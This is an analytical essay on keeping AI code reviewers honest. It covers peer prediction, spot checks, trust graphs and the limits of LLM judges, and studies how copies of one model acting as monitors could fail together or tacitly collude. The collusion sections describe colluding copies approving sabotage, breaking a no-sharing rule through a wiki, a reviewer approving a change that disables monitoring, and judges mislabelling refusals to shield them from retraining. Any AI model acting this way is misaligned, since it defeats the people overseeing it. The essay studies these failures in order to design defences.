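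The simplest rule pays two reviewers whenever they give the same verdict on a change. It fails because both can approve everything without reading it. Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues (2016), in *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction*, analyse a better rule that subtracts the agreement one would expect by chance. Each reviewer gets one point if their verdicts on the same change match. The rule then takes one reviewer's verdict on a second change and the other's verdict on a third, and deducts a point if those match. Verdicts on different changes can match only because of general habits, such as approving nearly everything. The expected payment is therefore

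P(same verdict on the same change) − P(same verdict on different changes)

In one of Shnayder and colleagues' examples, two honest evaluators choose between two verdicts, which we can call "sound" and "faulty". When they judge the same change, both say "sound" 40% of the time, both say "faulty" 30% of the time, and they disagree 30% of the time, so they match 70% of the time. Each calls 55% of changes sound, so their verdicts on different changes match 50.5% of the time (0.55² + 0.45²). Each evaluator's average score is the difference between these two rates, or 0.195 points.

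A reviewer that approves everything matches its partner just as often on different changes as on the same one, so it earns nothing, whatever the partner does. With two possible verdicts and positively correlated findings, no strategy that relies on those findings earns more than honesty. (If both reviewers swap the labels, they earn the same.)

The simple rule is less reliable for graded scores. Shnayder and colleagues examined 325,523 assessments that students on online courses gave each other, and found that the condition the rule needs held for only about a third of the three-point scales and none of the longer ones. Neighbouring grades are often positively correlated, so raters could gain by merging them, for example by reporting every 2 as a 1. A modified rule removes this incentive by counting positively correlated grades as a match.

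### An empty rule that pays better than honesty

Now suppose that both reviewers approve short changes and reject long ones, that half of all changes are short, and that length is unrelated to quality. The table shows what each reviewer earns on average.

| First reviewer's strategy | Second reviews honestly | Second approves everything | Second follows the length rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews honestly | 0.195 | 0 | 0 |
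| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Follows the length rule | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

Two reviewers that follow the length rule always match on the same change and match half the time on different changes, so they earn 0.5, more than twice the payment for honesty. If one of them starts reviewing honestly, its payment falls to zero.

A cleverer formula can't fix this in general. In *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) studied payment formulas that use only the evaluators' reports and don't require the designer to know how honest reports are distributed. They proved that for every such formula, there is a situation in which every evaluator prefers an empty rule to honesty. For example, if an easily observed cue produces exactly the same pattern of agreement as careful review, the formula must pay the same for both, but evaluators that use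 the cue save the effort of reviewing.

The theorem does not show that evaluators will settle on such a rule. In some experiments, people reported truthfully, but in another they coordinated on uninformative answers.

People have to find a common cue and expect others to use it, but copies of one model start with the same habits. If one copy tends to trust tidy code with plenty of comments, the others probably do too, and they can all follow the same empty rule without planning to. If the company rewarded agreement in training, it would strengthen the habit in every copy. This is an inference, since Gao and colleagues wrote about people. The copies would score well because their judgments are highly correlated, which is also why a panel of them is worth little more than one vote. If five copies overlooked the double refund and a sixth noticed it, the five would get credit for agreeing and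 the sixth would lose points.

### Peer prediction with language models

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, applied peer prediction to models' written answers. A separate model, called the expert, estimates how likely one model's answer is before and after reading another's. If A is the answer that receives the score and B is the other answer, the score is

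log P(B given A) − log P(B)

In peer prediction, an answer scores well if it helps an expert model predict what others will say. The expert doesn't need to know the answer to the question. In one experiment, researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model on deceptive answers, then retrained it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores. The model regained most of its lost accuracy, even though the expert had only 135 million parameters.

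The theorems behind the method cover a participant that deceives alone but not collusion, as Qiu and colleagues acknowledge. They also tested groups of four copies in which one, two or three were told to deceive. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, a lone deceiver scored worse than the honest copies, but deceivers scored better when they made up at least half the group. With a much smaller expert, the honest copies still scored better when the group was evenly split, and results were mixed when three of the four deceived.

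The choice of expert matters even without collusion. In another test, the correlation between an answer's score and its correctness was 0.19 with a half-billion-parameter expert and −0.16 with a 7-billion-parameter one. Qiu and colleagues suggest testing possible experts on a small set of questions with known answers, so even this method needs some trusted checking in practice. The method does worst when a problem affects the whole group, as a flaw in the weights shared by all the company's reviewers would.

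### Spot checks without peer prediction

If the company has some trusted answers, it can use them directly to reward reviewers. With probability p, it checks a verdict and pays the reviewer for agreeing with the trusted answer. Otherwise it pays a fixed amount. Gao and colleagues proved that this method needs no more checks than combining spot checks with peer prediction, and usually gives a stronger guarantee, under conditions that all the peer-prediction schemes they examined satisfy.

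The payments in the table show why. Suppose careful review takes effort equivalent to losing 0.01 points, and the company pays for agreement with trusted answers by the same formula. If the trusted checker agrees with honest reviewers as often as they agree with each other, a reviewer earns 0.195 points on a checked verdict for being honest and nothing for following the length rule. Honest review is then worth the effort if the company checks more than 0.01/0.195 of verdicts, or just over 5%, whatever the other reviewers do.

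If the company uses peer prediction for the unchecked verdicts, a reviewer whose colleagues all follow the length rule earns 0.5(1 − p) by joining them and 0.195p − 0.01 by reviewing honestly. Reviewing honestly earns more only if the company checks at least 73% of verdicts. Even the weaker goal of making honesty better for the group as a whole requires checking 63%. Peer prediction rewards reviewers for staying with the group, so the spot checks have to outweigh that reward as well as the effort of reviewing honestly.

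Gao and colleagues also report that the simpler method worked well in practice. They used their own system for three years in a large class, with teaching assistants checking some of the grades that students gave each other.

In *Spot Check Equivalence*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue that this conclusion is too general. They ask how cheaply a scheme can get evaluators to work harder, and they let effort take any value instead of just high or low. In simulations they cite, peer prediction motivated people who were already working fairly hard about as well as checking 20% of tasks did. This is a good reason to consider using peer prediction against laziness. But they assume that evaluators truthfully report whatever they observe, so their argument doesn't address reviewers that follow the length rule.

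A compromise is also possible, as in a scheme by de Alfaro and colleagues that Gao and colleagues describe. Trusted checks keep the top layer of graders honest, and peer prediction determines the rewards of each lower layer. The top layer has a reason to be honest whatever the others do. This gives the next layer a reason to be honest too, and so on down. Honesty is then the only stable outcome, provided that each grader knows which layer it is in.

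### How many false approvals escape

Suppose the company checks a random share s of all verdicts and the checks are always right. A single false approval escapes with probability 1 − s, so k false approvals all escape with probability

(1 − s)ᵏ

If the company checks 1% of verdicts (s) and there have been 300 false approvals (k), the chance that all of them escape is about 5%. In general, the company has a 95% chance of finding at least one false approval once there have been about 3/s of them. If it checks 5% of verdicts, that takes 59 false approvals. Detection takes longer if the trusted checker misses some faults. If it misses one in five, the chance that all 300 escape a 1% check rises from 5% to 9%.

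This kind of checking is more effective in one respect when the reviewers are copies, because the company can pool their results. Suppose each of its 10,000 reviewers makes one false approval. A 1% check will find about 100 of these approvals, but no reviewer's record will show more than one, and 99% of the records will be clean. The pattern is obvious if the company adds up the results for all instances with the same weights, as its register allows. It therefore needs only enough checks to judge the model, which is fewer than it would need to judge every instance.

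However, finding one false approval is informative only if honest reviewers rarely make them. In the example company, with one reviewer per change, reviewers mistakenly approve about 600 faulty changes a day, and a 1% check finds about six of these. If the reviewers also deliberately approved ten more faulty changes a day, the check would find one extra false approval every ten days on average. The company would need around 2,400 days to distinguish this increase from random variation using the count alone. It would also have to look at which faults the reviewers approved and what they wrote about them in their notes.

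### When a penalty deters

Checks can also deter. Let G be what a false approval is worth to the reviewer, and L what it loses if the company finds out. The reviewer expects to gain G and lose sL, so the penalty deters it only if

L > G/s

To deter cheating when it checks 1% of verdicts, the company must set a penalty more than 100 times the gain from cheating once. The threshold is the same for a reviewer that keeps cheating until the company catches it, because it can expect to have cheated 100 times by then.

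Xu and colleagues note that a few checks can motivate effort if the punishment is harsh enough, but that in most real applications payments can't go below zero. A company can withdraw or retrain an AI reviewer, but it can't make the penalty as large as it likes.

Deterrence is weakest against a single act with a very large gain. Suppose a reviewer with aims of its own can approve a change that would switch off the company's monitoring. A 1% check would miss that approval 99% of the time. Even certain detection afterwards won't deter the reviewer if the gain outweighs the largest penalty the company can impose, and once the change has taken effect, the company may no longer be able to impose any penalty. The company therefore has to check every such change before it goes live. This is practical if only a few of the 30,000 daily changes affect systems that important.

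Penalties during training work differently, because they change the model's weights whether or not the model anticipates them. But training doesn't correct a kind of false approval that never comes up in a training check, so it doesn't solve the problem of rare acts either.

### Recovering good items when most raters collude

Trusted ratings can also help the company decide which evaluators to believe. Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar (2016) proved in *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* that a manager can pick out the best items even if most raters collude.

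In the basic version, there are n raters and n items, and the manager wants the best share β of the items. At least a share α of the raters are reliable, which means that their ratings match the manager's on average and that their errors are independent. The rest may do anything, including coordinate with full knowledge of how the reliable raters behave. Each rater rates about k randomly assigned items, and the manager rates k₀. With 99% probability, the manager can find a set of items whose average quality, on a scale from 0 to 1, is within ε of the best possible if

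k is at least of the order of 1/(βα³ε⁴), and

k₀ is at least of the order of log(1/(αβε))/(βε²)

Neither number depends on n, so the manager's work doesn't grow with the size of the group.

Reliable raters roughly agree, so they form a large cluster with similar ratings. If a quarter of the raters are reliable, there can be at most four separate clusters that large. The manager compares each cluster with a few trusted ratings and keeps the one that matches best. Two raters will rarely have rated the same items, so the algorithm fills in the missing ratings by assuming that the reliable raters' rows in the full table are nearly the same. It also makes every rater select the same number of items, so that a spammer that praises half of them gains no more influence than an honest rater that praises a tenth.

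If fewer than half the raters are reliable, the manager needs the trusted ratings. Without them, the colluders could copy the reliable raters' pattern of ratings exactly but shuffle the items, and the manager couldn't tell which group was reliable. Dan created the same problem when he copied the library's trust graph. Here the manager's ratings serve as the trusted seed.

The manager has a modest amount of work to do, but the raters may have much more. Suppose half the raters are reliable and the manager wants the best half of the items. Leaving out constant factors, which the theorem doesn't state, an error of 0.3 requires about 60 ratings from the manager and 2,000 from each rater. An error of 0.1 requires about 740 from the manager and 160,000 from each rater, which is more than five times the company's daily number of changes. Steinhardt and colleagues say the number of ratings needed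 from each rater can probably be reduced, but the manager's number is already close to the minimum.

Sybils greatly increase each rater's work because they reduce α, the share of raters who are reliable. If false accounts cut α from a half to a tenth, the work rises 125-fold. The theorem tolerates a dishonest majority, but someone still has to limit the number of identities.

### Limiting the loss from each dishonest participant

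Christiano (2014), in *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems*, studied participants that learn whom to trust from the results of their dealings. In each round, two of N users have a chance to interact. If they do, each receives a payoff between −B and B. The goal is for the honest users to do nearly as well as if they had known each other from the start and dealt only with each other. Christiano's protocol keeps their total loss, compared with that ideal, to the order of

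B(NT²)^(1/3)

after T rounds. If there are k rounds per user, then T = kN, and the loss is of the order of BNk^(2/3). Each additional dishonest user therefore adds on the order of Bk^(2/3), however many others there are. Leaving out constant factors, a dishonest user costs the honest ones about 100B over 1,000 interactions, compared with up to 1,000B if they had no protection.

The protocol begins by letting everyone interact and keeps a probability that each pair will do so. After each result, a learning algorithm makes small changes to these probabilities, cutting some pairs apart and joining others. If the honest users were doing much worse than they would alone, a simple adjustment that joined them all to each other and cut them off from everyone else would help a great deal. The algorithm doesn't know who is honest, but it provably does almost as well as the best adjustment of this kind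 would have, so the honest users can't do much worse than they would alone.

No protocol can reduce the loss per dishonest user below the order of Bk^(1/2), or about 32B in the example. In the proof, every payoff is a coin toss between a gain and an equal loss. No protocol can then gain on average, but with hindsight one can always find a group whose members were lucky with each other. Some losses are unavoidable because it takes experience to tell dishonesty from bad luck.

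The table compares the main premises of the two theorems with the example company. None of this research is about AI reviewers, so the last column is an inference.

| Premise | Theorem | Does it hold in the example company? |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable raters make independent errors | Steinhardt and colleagues | Probably not, if they are copies |
| The manager assigns items at random and can rate some correctly on average | Steinhardt and colleagues | Yes, for faults that people can recognise |
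| Participants learn the result of one interaction before the next | Christiano | Only for harm that appears quickly |
| No single interaction costs more than B | Christiano | Only if B is large enough to cover the worst fault |
| Honest participants follow the protocol even if lying would pay | Christiano | Yes, if the company runs it centrally |
| Identities are verifiable | Christiano | Yes, because the company keeps a register |

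The most important premise is that harm eventually becomes visible. A double refund will show up in the accounts, and the company can then reduce its trust in the reviewers that approved it. But a hidden way into the system may cause no visible harm until an attacker uses it, and until then the protocol would count the approval as a success. The limit is also proportional to B, so it is of little use if a single mistake could ruin the company.

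Verifiable identities matter because the limit applies to each dishonest user separately. Christiano says the limit is too weak to discourage an attacker who can create many accounts, and suggests that newcomers pay a deposit large enough to cover the damage they could do. The company has the opposite problem if it starts a fresh reviewer for every change, because each instance then has a history of only one interaction, which gives the protocol almost no information about it. The company would have to keep one record for the model's weights instead of a separate record for each session.

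### How many trusted answers a judge can save

*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves a limit on how many trusted answers a company can save by having an AI judge do most of the checking. The task is to estimate how often a model's work is correct, using a few trusted answers and any number of verdicts from the judge.

The natural method is to take the judge's average score on a large sample, use the trusted answers to measure how far the judge is off on average, and correct for the difference. If r is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth, the best version of this method is worth at most

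1/(1 − r²)

times as many trusted answers as the company actually has. No other unbiased method does better, if judge and truth both give yes-or-no scores and the company picks the items to check at random. Dorner and colleagues then proved that r² is at most one half if the judge agrees with the truth no more often than the model's own work is correct. A judge no more capable than the model can therefore at best halve the number of trusted answers needed.

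In the example company, 90% of changes are sound when they reach review. To estimate that share to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence, the company would need about 3,460 trusted answers. It could add unlimited verdicts from a reviewer that misses one fault in five and wrongly rejects one sound change in ten. This reviewer is right 89% of the time, so the limit applies. Its r² is about 0.31, so the company would still need about 2,380 trusted answers. With a reviewer that approved everything, it would still need about 3,460.

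In experiments with multiple-choice questions and chatbot comparisons, the saving stayed below a factor of two except when leading models judged a much weaker one. Using the judge's confidence instead of a plain yes or no increased the saving somewhat, but it remained below a factor of two when the judged model was stronger.

Skipping the correction would be worse. If several models are right wherever the judge is right, and differ only in how many of the judge's mistakes they avoid, the judge will rank them in reverse order of accuracy, because it marks each avoided mistake as an error.

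The limit has exceptions. Checking may be much easier than doing the work, as when a software test can reproduce a bug. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model could cut the number of trusted answers needed by up to a factor of four. The limit also applies only to estimating an average, so a weaker judge may still find individual faults that a person can then confirm.

### What disagreement proves without trusted answers

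Some errors can be detected without a trusted answer, because reviewers that disagree can't all be right. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) turns this into a test. The company sets a required accuracy for its judges, then checks whether any possible set of right answers would make them all that accurate. If none would, at least one judge is less accurate than required.

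Suppose two reviewers each judge the same 1,000 changes sound or faulty, and they disagree on 150. Each disagreement means one error, so together they made at least 150 errors, and at least one of them was wrong on 75 or more changes. If the company requires 95% accuracy, which allows 50 errors, at least one reviewer has failed. An alarm based on disagreements doesn't identify which one, but it is never false if each change really is either sound or faulty.

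Corrada-Emmanuel's illustration seems to be mistaken. GPT-4 and a group of people each sorted 25 comparisons of chatbot answers into three categories, and Corrada-Emmanuel concludes that one of the two graders must have been right no more than half the time in some category. But there is a set of right answers that would make both graders at least 60% accurate in every category. The principle still holds, but triggering this kind of alarm takes more disagreement than these two graders showed.

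The more serious limit is that comparing the judges' answers can't reveal a mistake when they all give the same wrong answer. Of the 51 language-inference items that all nine of Kohli's judges got wrong, a comparison would have flagged 22, because the judges gave different wrong answers. It would have missed the other 29, because they all gave the same one.

The company can send its human checkers to the disagreements, since each disagreement is certain to contain an error. But it also has to check some unanimous approvals at random, or nobody would look at a change like the double refund.

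## When collusion defeats monitoring by copies of the same model

Unanimous approval is strong evidence only if the reviewers fail independently of each other. The theorems about trust graphs also depend on whether failures are independent. In untrusted monitoring, the monitor is often a copy of the model it watches. None of the theorems is about AI systems, so every step in applying them to this setting is an inference.

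### Reviewers as a trust graph

In the example company's graph, each instance is a point and the engineers are the trusted seed. When the company accepts a reviewer's approval of a writer's change, a link forms between the reviewer and the writer. If the change is faulty and the reviewer honestly missed the fault, the link is an attack edge and the reviewer is a mistaken voucher.

SybilLimit counts an honest member as a Sybil once the attacker controls its account. A reviewer that recognises a fault and approves it anyway should count as a Sybil too. The attack edge is then the link through which an engineer or an honest reviewer came to trust it. So a shared willingness to collude removes honest members as well as adding attack edges, while a shared blind spot only adds attack edges.

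SybilLimit doesn't fit approvals perfectly, because its links are lasting, mutual relationships between people, whereas an approval goes one way and covers a single change. Advogato's flow theorem fits better because vouches in Advogato also go one way.

The argument that copies defeat these theorems has three premises:

1. The limits are useful only if attack edges are scarce. SybilLimit admits more Sybils with each attack edge and guarantees nothing once there are too many, and the flow theorem adds up what every mistaken voucher can pass on.
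2. Attack edges stay scarce because the attacker has to win them one at a time. In the tool library, Dan has to earn each member's trust separately.
3. Copies of a model share its flaws, so a change that gets past one copy will probably get past the rest.

If all three hold, one success can give the attacker thousands of attack edges. The theorems are still true, but the limits they set are too high to protect anyone. The outcome depends heavily, though, on how far copies share their flaws.

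### 10,000 reviewers and one bad change

Suppose each of the company's 10,000 reviewers has a 1% chance of approving a given bad change. If they err independently, about 100 will approve it, and almost always between 70 and 130. If their errors are perfectly correlated, there is a 99% chance that none will approve it and a 1% chance that all 10,000 will.

| | Independent reviewers | Identical copies, 99% of the time | Identical copies, 1% of the time |
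|---|---|---|---|
| Attack edges | about 100 | 0 | 10,000 |
| SybilLimit's condition (well below about 1,100 attack edges) | holds | holds | fails |
| Most bad reviewers that mistaken graders can admit | about 96 | 0 | 9,580 |
| Five random reviewers all approve | 1 in 10 billion | never | always |

SybilLimit requires the number of attack edges to stay below the order of n/log n, which is about 1,100 for 10,000 honest members. This figure leaves out constant factors, but 100 attack edges is well below it and 10,000 is far above it. With walks of 10 steps, the bound on the share of walks that escape, gl/n, is 10% for 100 attack edges but 1,000% for 10,000, which is uninformative because a share can't exceed 100%.

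The third row uses the earlier certification scheme, in which 400 second-level graders have a total of 9,580 units to pass on, and assumes that only those graders can be fooled. If 1% of them are independently fooled by a certain kind of bad candidate, those four graders can admit about 96 bad reviewers. If all 400 are fooled together, they can admit 9,580.

The average number of attack edges is 100 in both cases, so a company that measures only its reviewers' average error rate can't tell which case it is in. It also has to measure how often the reviewers miss the same faults.

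If five identical copies have a 1% chance of all missing a bad change, an attacker that submits 100 different bad changes has a 63% chance of getting at least one through. Against five independent reviewers that each miss 1% of bad changes, the chance is one in 100 million. Once a change has fooled the identical copies, the attacker can reuse the same trick until somebody else notices it.

### How close real copies come

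Real copies fall between these extremes, but closer to the bad one. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, Zhang and Martinez (2025) asked seven openly available models to judge whether a proposed answer agreed with a reference answer, and collected ten verdicts from each model on each item. On the part of the benchmark with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the correlation between a model's repeated verdicts ranged from 0.50 to 0.93.

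In their statistical model, each item has its own chance of misleading the judge. If the average error rate is ε and the correlation is ρ, the chance that k copies all err is

ε × (εs + 1)/(s + 1) × … × (εs + k − 1)/(s + k − 1), where s = (1 − ρ)/ρ.

The table applies this formula to an error rate of 1%.

| | Independent | ρ = 0.50 | ρ = 0.93 | Identical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five err | 0.00000001% | 0.20% | 0.86% | 1% |
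| All ten err | practically never | 0.10% | 0.81% | 1% |

Even at the lowest correlation, five copies are about 20 million times as likely to fail together as five independent reviewers. Doubling the panel to ten copies only halves that risk. At that correlation, about 91% of bad changes would fool none of the company's 10,000 reviewers, while 0.7% would fool more than half of them.

These figures are rough because the judges had at most 32 billion parameters and usually erred much more often than 1% of the time, and nobody has checked that the formula holds for rare errors. But Zhang and Martinez also found that a standard method of estimating error rates from repeated verdicts, which ignores the correlation by treating the verdicts as independent, underestimated the total error rate in all 42 settings they tested.

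Improving a model may mainly remove the errors that a panel of its copies would have caught anyway. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) distinguishes errors that vary when a model answers a question several times from errors that it repeats every time. A panel can catch the varying errors by comparing answers. Across nine model sizes from the Qwen and Llama families, the varying errors became rarer as the models grew, while the repeated ones stayed about as common or became slightly more so.

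### Collusion without communication

All these reviewers are honest. Colluding copies could fail together in the same way, and they might not need to exchange a single message.

Collusion in code review takes very little coordination. A reviewer only has to approve a fault it has recognised, without choosing a partner, a time or a password. If copies share a disposition to do that, each can act on it alone. To protect refusals from retraining, the Claude judges mislabelled them without any contact with the model they were judging.

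Coordination is harder when there are many ways to collude and the copies must settle on the same one. Suppose two people win a prize if they separately name the same number from 1 to 100. Many people choose 1, 50 or 100 because those numbers stand out. The economist Thomas Schelling studied such choices, now called focal points or Schelling points.

*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa et al., 2026) tested more than 20 models on coordination questions from earlier experiments with people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. The models often matched or beat the people, though people did clearly better than the models on the Nottingham questions when trying to coordinate. Models from the same family coordinated substantially better than a mixed group. More reasoning did not improve coordination and sometimes worsened it, because a model could reason its way to an arbitrary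 choice, such as the first option on a shuffled list.

Those models were following instructions. In *More than Independent*, Tan, Olhava and colleagues (2026) tested whether copies would coordinate when the rules forbade it. Copies of one model took a four-question quiz, each with notes that answered only two of the questions. They could all write on a shared wiki, but it had no search function or list of pages, so a copy could find another's answer only by guessing the exact title of the page it was on. The prompt banned sharing answers and did not mention that the other players were copies.

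On average across five models, copies obtained 17% of their missing answers this way in pairs and 56% in groups of 128. In the largest groups, the rate ranged from 13% to 93% across models. The copies found each other because they chose similar page titles. For one model, Qwen3-8B, 51% of the titles repeated the question's wording.

The copies did communicate through the wiki, and the only thing they agreed on without communicating was to use it. Cheating in a quiz is also very different from approving sabotage. But the experiment is good evidence that a company can't prevent coordination just by keeping copies from arranging it beforehand.

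Collusion also depends on the model and the prompt. With 16 copies, Claude Opus 4.6 never colluded when the prompt contained the rule, but colluded in 55% of cases without it. Claude Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 essentially never colluded either way. Across 14 models, the more capable ones did not collude more.

### Looking for collusion inside the model

Reading what colluders write may not expose them if they don't need to talk. Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, simulated committees in which some agents secretly worked towards a particular decision. In 57% of attempts, no colluder argued for that decision in public before the vote.

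Other researchers have tried probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's activations (the numbers it computes as it writes). Published probes had seemed almost perfect at finding colluders, but in those tests the researchers had told every colluder, and no honest agent, to collude, so a probe could succeed by detecting the instruction.

Mohsin and Rahman therefore added agents that received the instruction and refused it. One published probe could not distinguish these agents from the colluders at all. A reconstruction of another detector flagged 88% of the colluders but also 85% of those that refused. A company that relied on such a detector might remove the reviewers that had refused to collude.

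Another of their tests is closer to the problem of copies. They trained a collusive goal into some agents' weights and left it out of every prompt. Their probes scored these agents higher than honest ones in 99.5% of comparisons. This is encouraging, but the probes may have picked up some other trace of the training, and a goal that arises by accident might look different from one that researchers trained in.

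### Whether developers can avoid collusion

Eric Drexler argues in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* that developers can easily prevent collusion, even among systems far more intelligent than people. The essay, which restates part of an earlier report, *Reframing Superintelligence*, lists conditions that make collusion easier: few participants, a plan that works even if some refuse to join, similar histories and aims, free communication, repeated decisions that the others can observe, and shared knowledge of these conditions. Developers can arrange the opposite of each, and they often have other reasons to do so, since competing systems with different strengths also give better answers.

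The example company already meets some of Drexler's conditions for preventing collusion. It has thousands of reviewers, and it can start a new session for each change so that no reviewer builds a history with another. But large numbers help only if collusion requires every reviewer to take part. In Tan and colleagues' game, one matching page was enough, so each extra copy made collusion easier. Similarly, extra reviewers give a writer more chances to find a colluder if a single approval releases a change. Requiring five approvals would help because each additional reviewer that must approve could refuse.

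Copies also fail the condition that matters most here, because they have the same training and may have the same aims. Some AI safety researchers go further and expect capable systems of any origin to collude whenever they would all gain, since each could predict how the others would reason, which is easiest for copies.

Suppose two copies review the same change, and both recognise a fault that they would like to let through. The company offers a bonus for reporting the fault. The table shows what each outcome is worth to the first reviewer.

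| First reviewer | Second approves | Second reports |
|---|---|---|
| Approves | 3 | 0 |
| Reports | 4 | 1 |

The first reviewer gains a point by reporting, whatever the second does, so it will report if it takes the other's choice as given. But if it expects its copy to reason exactly as it does, it will compare only the two cases in which both act alike. It gets 3 points if both approve and 1 if both report, so it approves. A bonus that would stop two unrelated reviewers from colluding may therefore not stop two copies.

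It is uncertain whether today's models reason like this. The models that Hao and Ho tested rarely regarded a copy as themselves until a little training taught them to. The two sides also disagree less than it may seem, because Drexler holds only that some arrangements prevent collusion, and his case relies on diversity, which an arrangement made up entirely of copies lacks.

### A copy in a different role

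A better defence of copies is that a monitor and a writer with the same weights can behave differently because their inputs differ. The monitor is told to look for faults, sees a finished change instead of a task, and has none of the writer's working notes. In Vaid's experiments, a reviewer rejected nearly every cheat by workers running the same model. Even agents with the same prompt can decide differently. When Mohsin and Rahman let such agents choose whether to collude, some joined and others refused.

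Roles don't always help, however. Earlier research that Mohsin and Rahman cite found that agents reviewing each other's work colluded even though nobody had asked them to.

A difference in roles also separates the reviewers only from the writer, not from each other. The company's 10,000 reviewers all have the same role and much the same instructions, so the role will probably either make all of them honest or fail with most of them.

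In the worst case, all 10,000 reviewers would be willing to collude. They would then all count as Sybils, and the engineers would be the only honest members of the graph. With 50 engineers, n/log n is about 13, so if they relied on just 20 reviewers, they would have more attack edges than SybilLimit's condition allows. A reviewer's good record would not help much because, as Yu and colleagues warn, a Sybil can behave well until it attacks.

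### Drawing reviewers at random from a mixed pool

Suppose that a fifth of the reviewers collude and that a change needs three approvals. A writer that could choose its reviewers would pick three colluders and succeed every time. If the company draws three reviewers at random, the chance that all of them are colluders is 0.2³, or 0.8%. All three must be required to approve, because if two approvals were enough, the chance of drawing enough colluders would be 10.4%. The writer must also be unable to withdraw a change and try again with new reviewers. With 100 draws, the chance that at least one panel consists entirely of colluders is 55%.

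The calculation holds if "a fifth" means that 2,000 of the 10,000 reviewers run a model that colludes and the rest run models that don't. But if all the reviewers are copies of one model, and the company thinks there is a 20% chance that this model colludes, the chance of drawing three colluders is also 20%. Random assignment doesn't reduce that chance, because either all the reviewers collude or none do.

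A company that knows which model each reviewer runs can lower the chance of a panel made up entirely of colluders. Suppose there are five models with 2,000 reviewers each, and the company always picks one reviewer from each of three different models. If only one or two of the models collude, no such panel is possible. If three of them collude with each other, the chance is 10%, compared with 21.6% for a random draw.

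Mixing models may also make collusion harder. When Tan and colleagues put Qwen3-8B and Gemma 3 27B in one group, it colluded less than the average for the two models alone, weighted by the number of copies of each. The two models favored different page titles, so copies mostly found others of the same model. This protection is weaker in code review, where reviewers can approve a fault without finding each other.

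A mixed pool also has to be good at finding honest mistakes, and the evidence on this is fairly favourable. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found that checking by a model from another family was often more useful than self-checking. As models became stronger, they got worse at checking their own answers and better at checking other families' answers. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026), leading models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic checked work against written criteria. Their errors overlapped by an average of only 20.6% on coding tasks and 16.1% on research tasks.

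Song (2026) tested the choice the example company faces in *When Does a Second Model Help?*. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, and planted five errors in each. Two reviews by fresh copies together found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by a copy and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7%. Other pairings of the same runs found fewer, but every mixed pair found at least 44.7%.

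The gain may come from GPT-5.4's ability rather than from its being a different model, since two GPT-5.4 reviews did almost as well as the mixed pair. Even the mixed pair missed 65 of the 150 errors. On code alone, a single review by a copy scored slightly better than one by GPT-5.4, mainly because it raised fewer false alarms. The study is small, has one author, and used a program to decide which errors each review had found. It supports adding a strong outside reviewer but not removing the copy.

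### A weaker model that the company trusts

The company could also use a model it believes is too limited to collude as the monitor. It may make many mistakes, but it won't hide what it finds.

In Song's results, Gemini 2.5 Flash, the weakest of the outside reviewers, found 23.9% of the errors in an average review when it saw only the finished work. A copy of the writer found 27.1% under the same conditions. If the copy colludes with probability q and reports nothing when it does, it finds an average of 27.1% × (1 − q), so these results suggest that the weaker model is the better choice once q exceeds about 12%. This assumes that deliberate faults are as easy to find as Song's planted errors. That assumption favors the weaker model, because a capable writer trying to get a fault past it would probably choose one the model couldn't understand.

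The company can use both a copy and the weaker model. If both review every change and either can block it, a colluding copy can't overrule the weaker model, and an honest copy will catch some faults that the weaker model misses. But this produces more false alarms.

A model's weakness is not enough reason to trust it. In Tan and colleagues' game, the small Qwen3-8B model broke the rule against sharing in 62% of cases with 16 copies, while Claude Opus 4.6 never did. A weak model is unlikely to carry out an elaborate plot, but it may still break rules, so the company would still need to test it with spot checks.

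### Separated witnesses

In a multi-prover interactive proof, which Ben-Or, Goldwasser, Kilian and Wigderson introduced in 1988, a verifier with limited computing power questions two or more powerful but untrusted provers. The provers may agree on any strategy beforehand, but they can't communicate once the questions begin. Detectives similarly question suspects in separate rooms so that the suspects can't adjust their stories to each other.

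Suppose the provers claim that they can colour a map of 10 regions and 20 borders with three colours so that no two neighbours match. The verifier repeats the following test:

1. It tosses a coin.
2. If the coin lands heads, it picks a region at random and asks both provers for its colour. The answers must be the same.
3. If it lands tails, it picks a border at random and asks one prover about the region on one side and the other prover about the region on the other side. The answers must be different.

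Each prover hears the name of only one region and doesn't know how the coin landed. Whatever they agreed beforehand, each prover's strategy amounts to a coloured map from which it reads its answers. (They could choose among several such maps at random, but their chance of passing would then only be an average over those maps.)

If the claim is false, they can't always pass. When their two maps differ somewhere, the verifier finds the difference in each round with probability at least 1/2 × 1/10, or 1 in 20. When the maps are the same, at least one border must have the same colour on both sides, and the verifier finds it in each round with probability at least 1/2 × 1/20, or 1 in 40. After 200 rounds, the chance that they have passed every round is below 1%.

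If the provers could talk, they would always pass. They would compare questions, then give the same colour if they were asked about the same region and different colours if they weren't. Babai, Fortnow and Lund later showed that by questioning separated provers, a verifier can check statements whose written proofs would be far too long for it to read.

The theorem seems encouraging for monitoring by copies because it allows for provers that have agreed on a strategy, and copies with a shared disposition are like such provers. But several things about the map case don't carry over to code review.

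Most importantly, the method works only if false claims lead to contradictions. The verifier knows that neighbouring regions must differ in colour, and any false colouring breaks that rule somewhere. But if the company asks its reviewers whether a change is sound, colluders can all say yes without contradicting one another. The theorem of Babai, Fortnow and Lund covers a vast range of statements, but only precise mathematical ones, and the company has no precise mathematical definition of safe payment code.

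Honest reviewers can also fail the test. Many maps have several valid colourings, so even honest provers must agree on one before the questions start. Similarly, two honest reviewers may describe the same code differently, or one may make a mistake, so the company would have to investigate many contradictions that collusion didn't cause.

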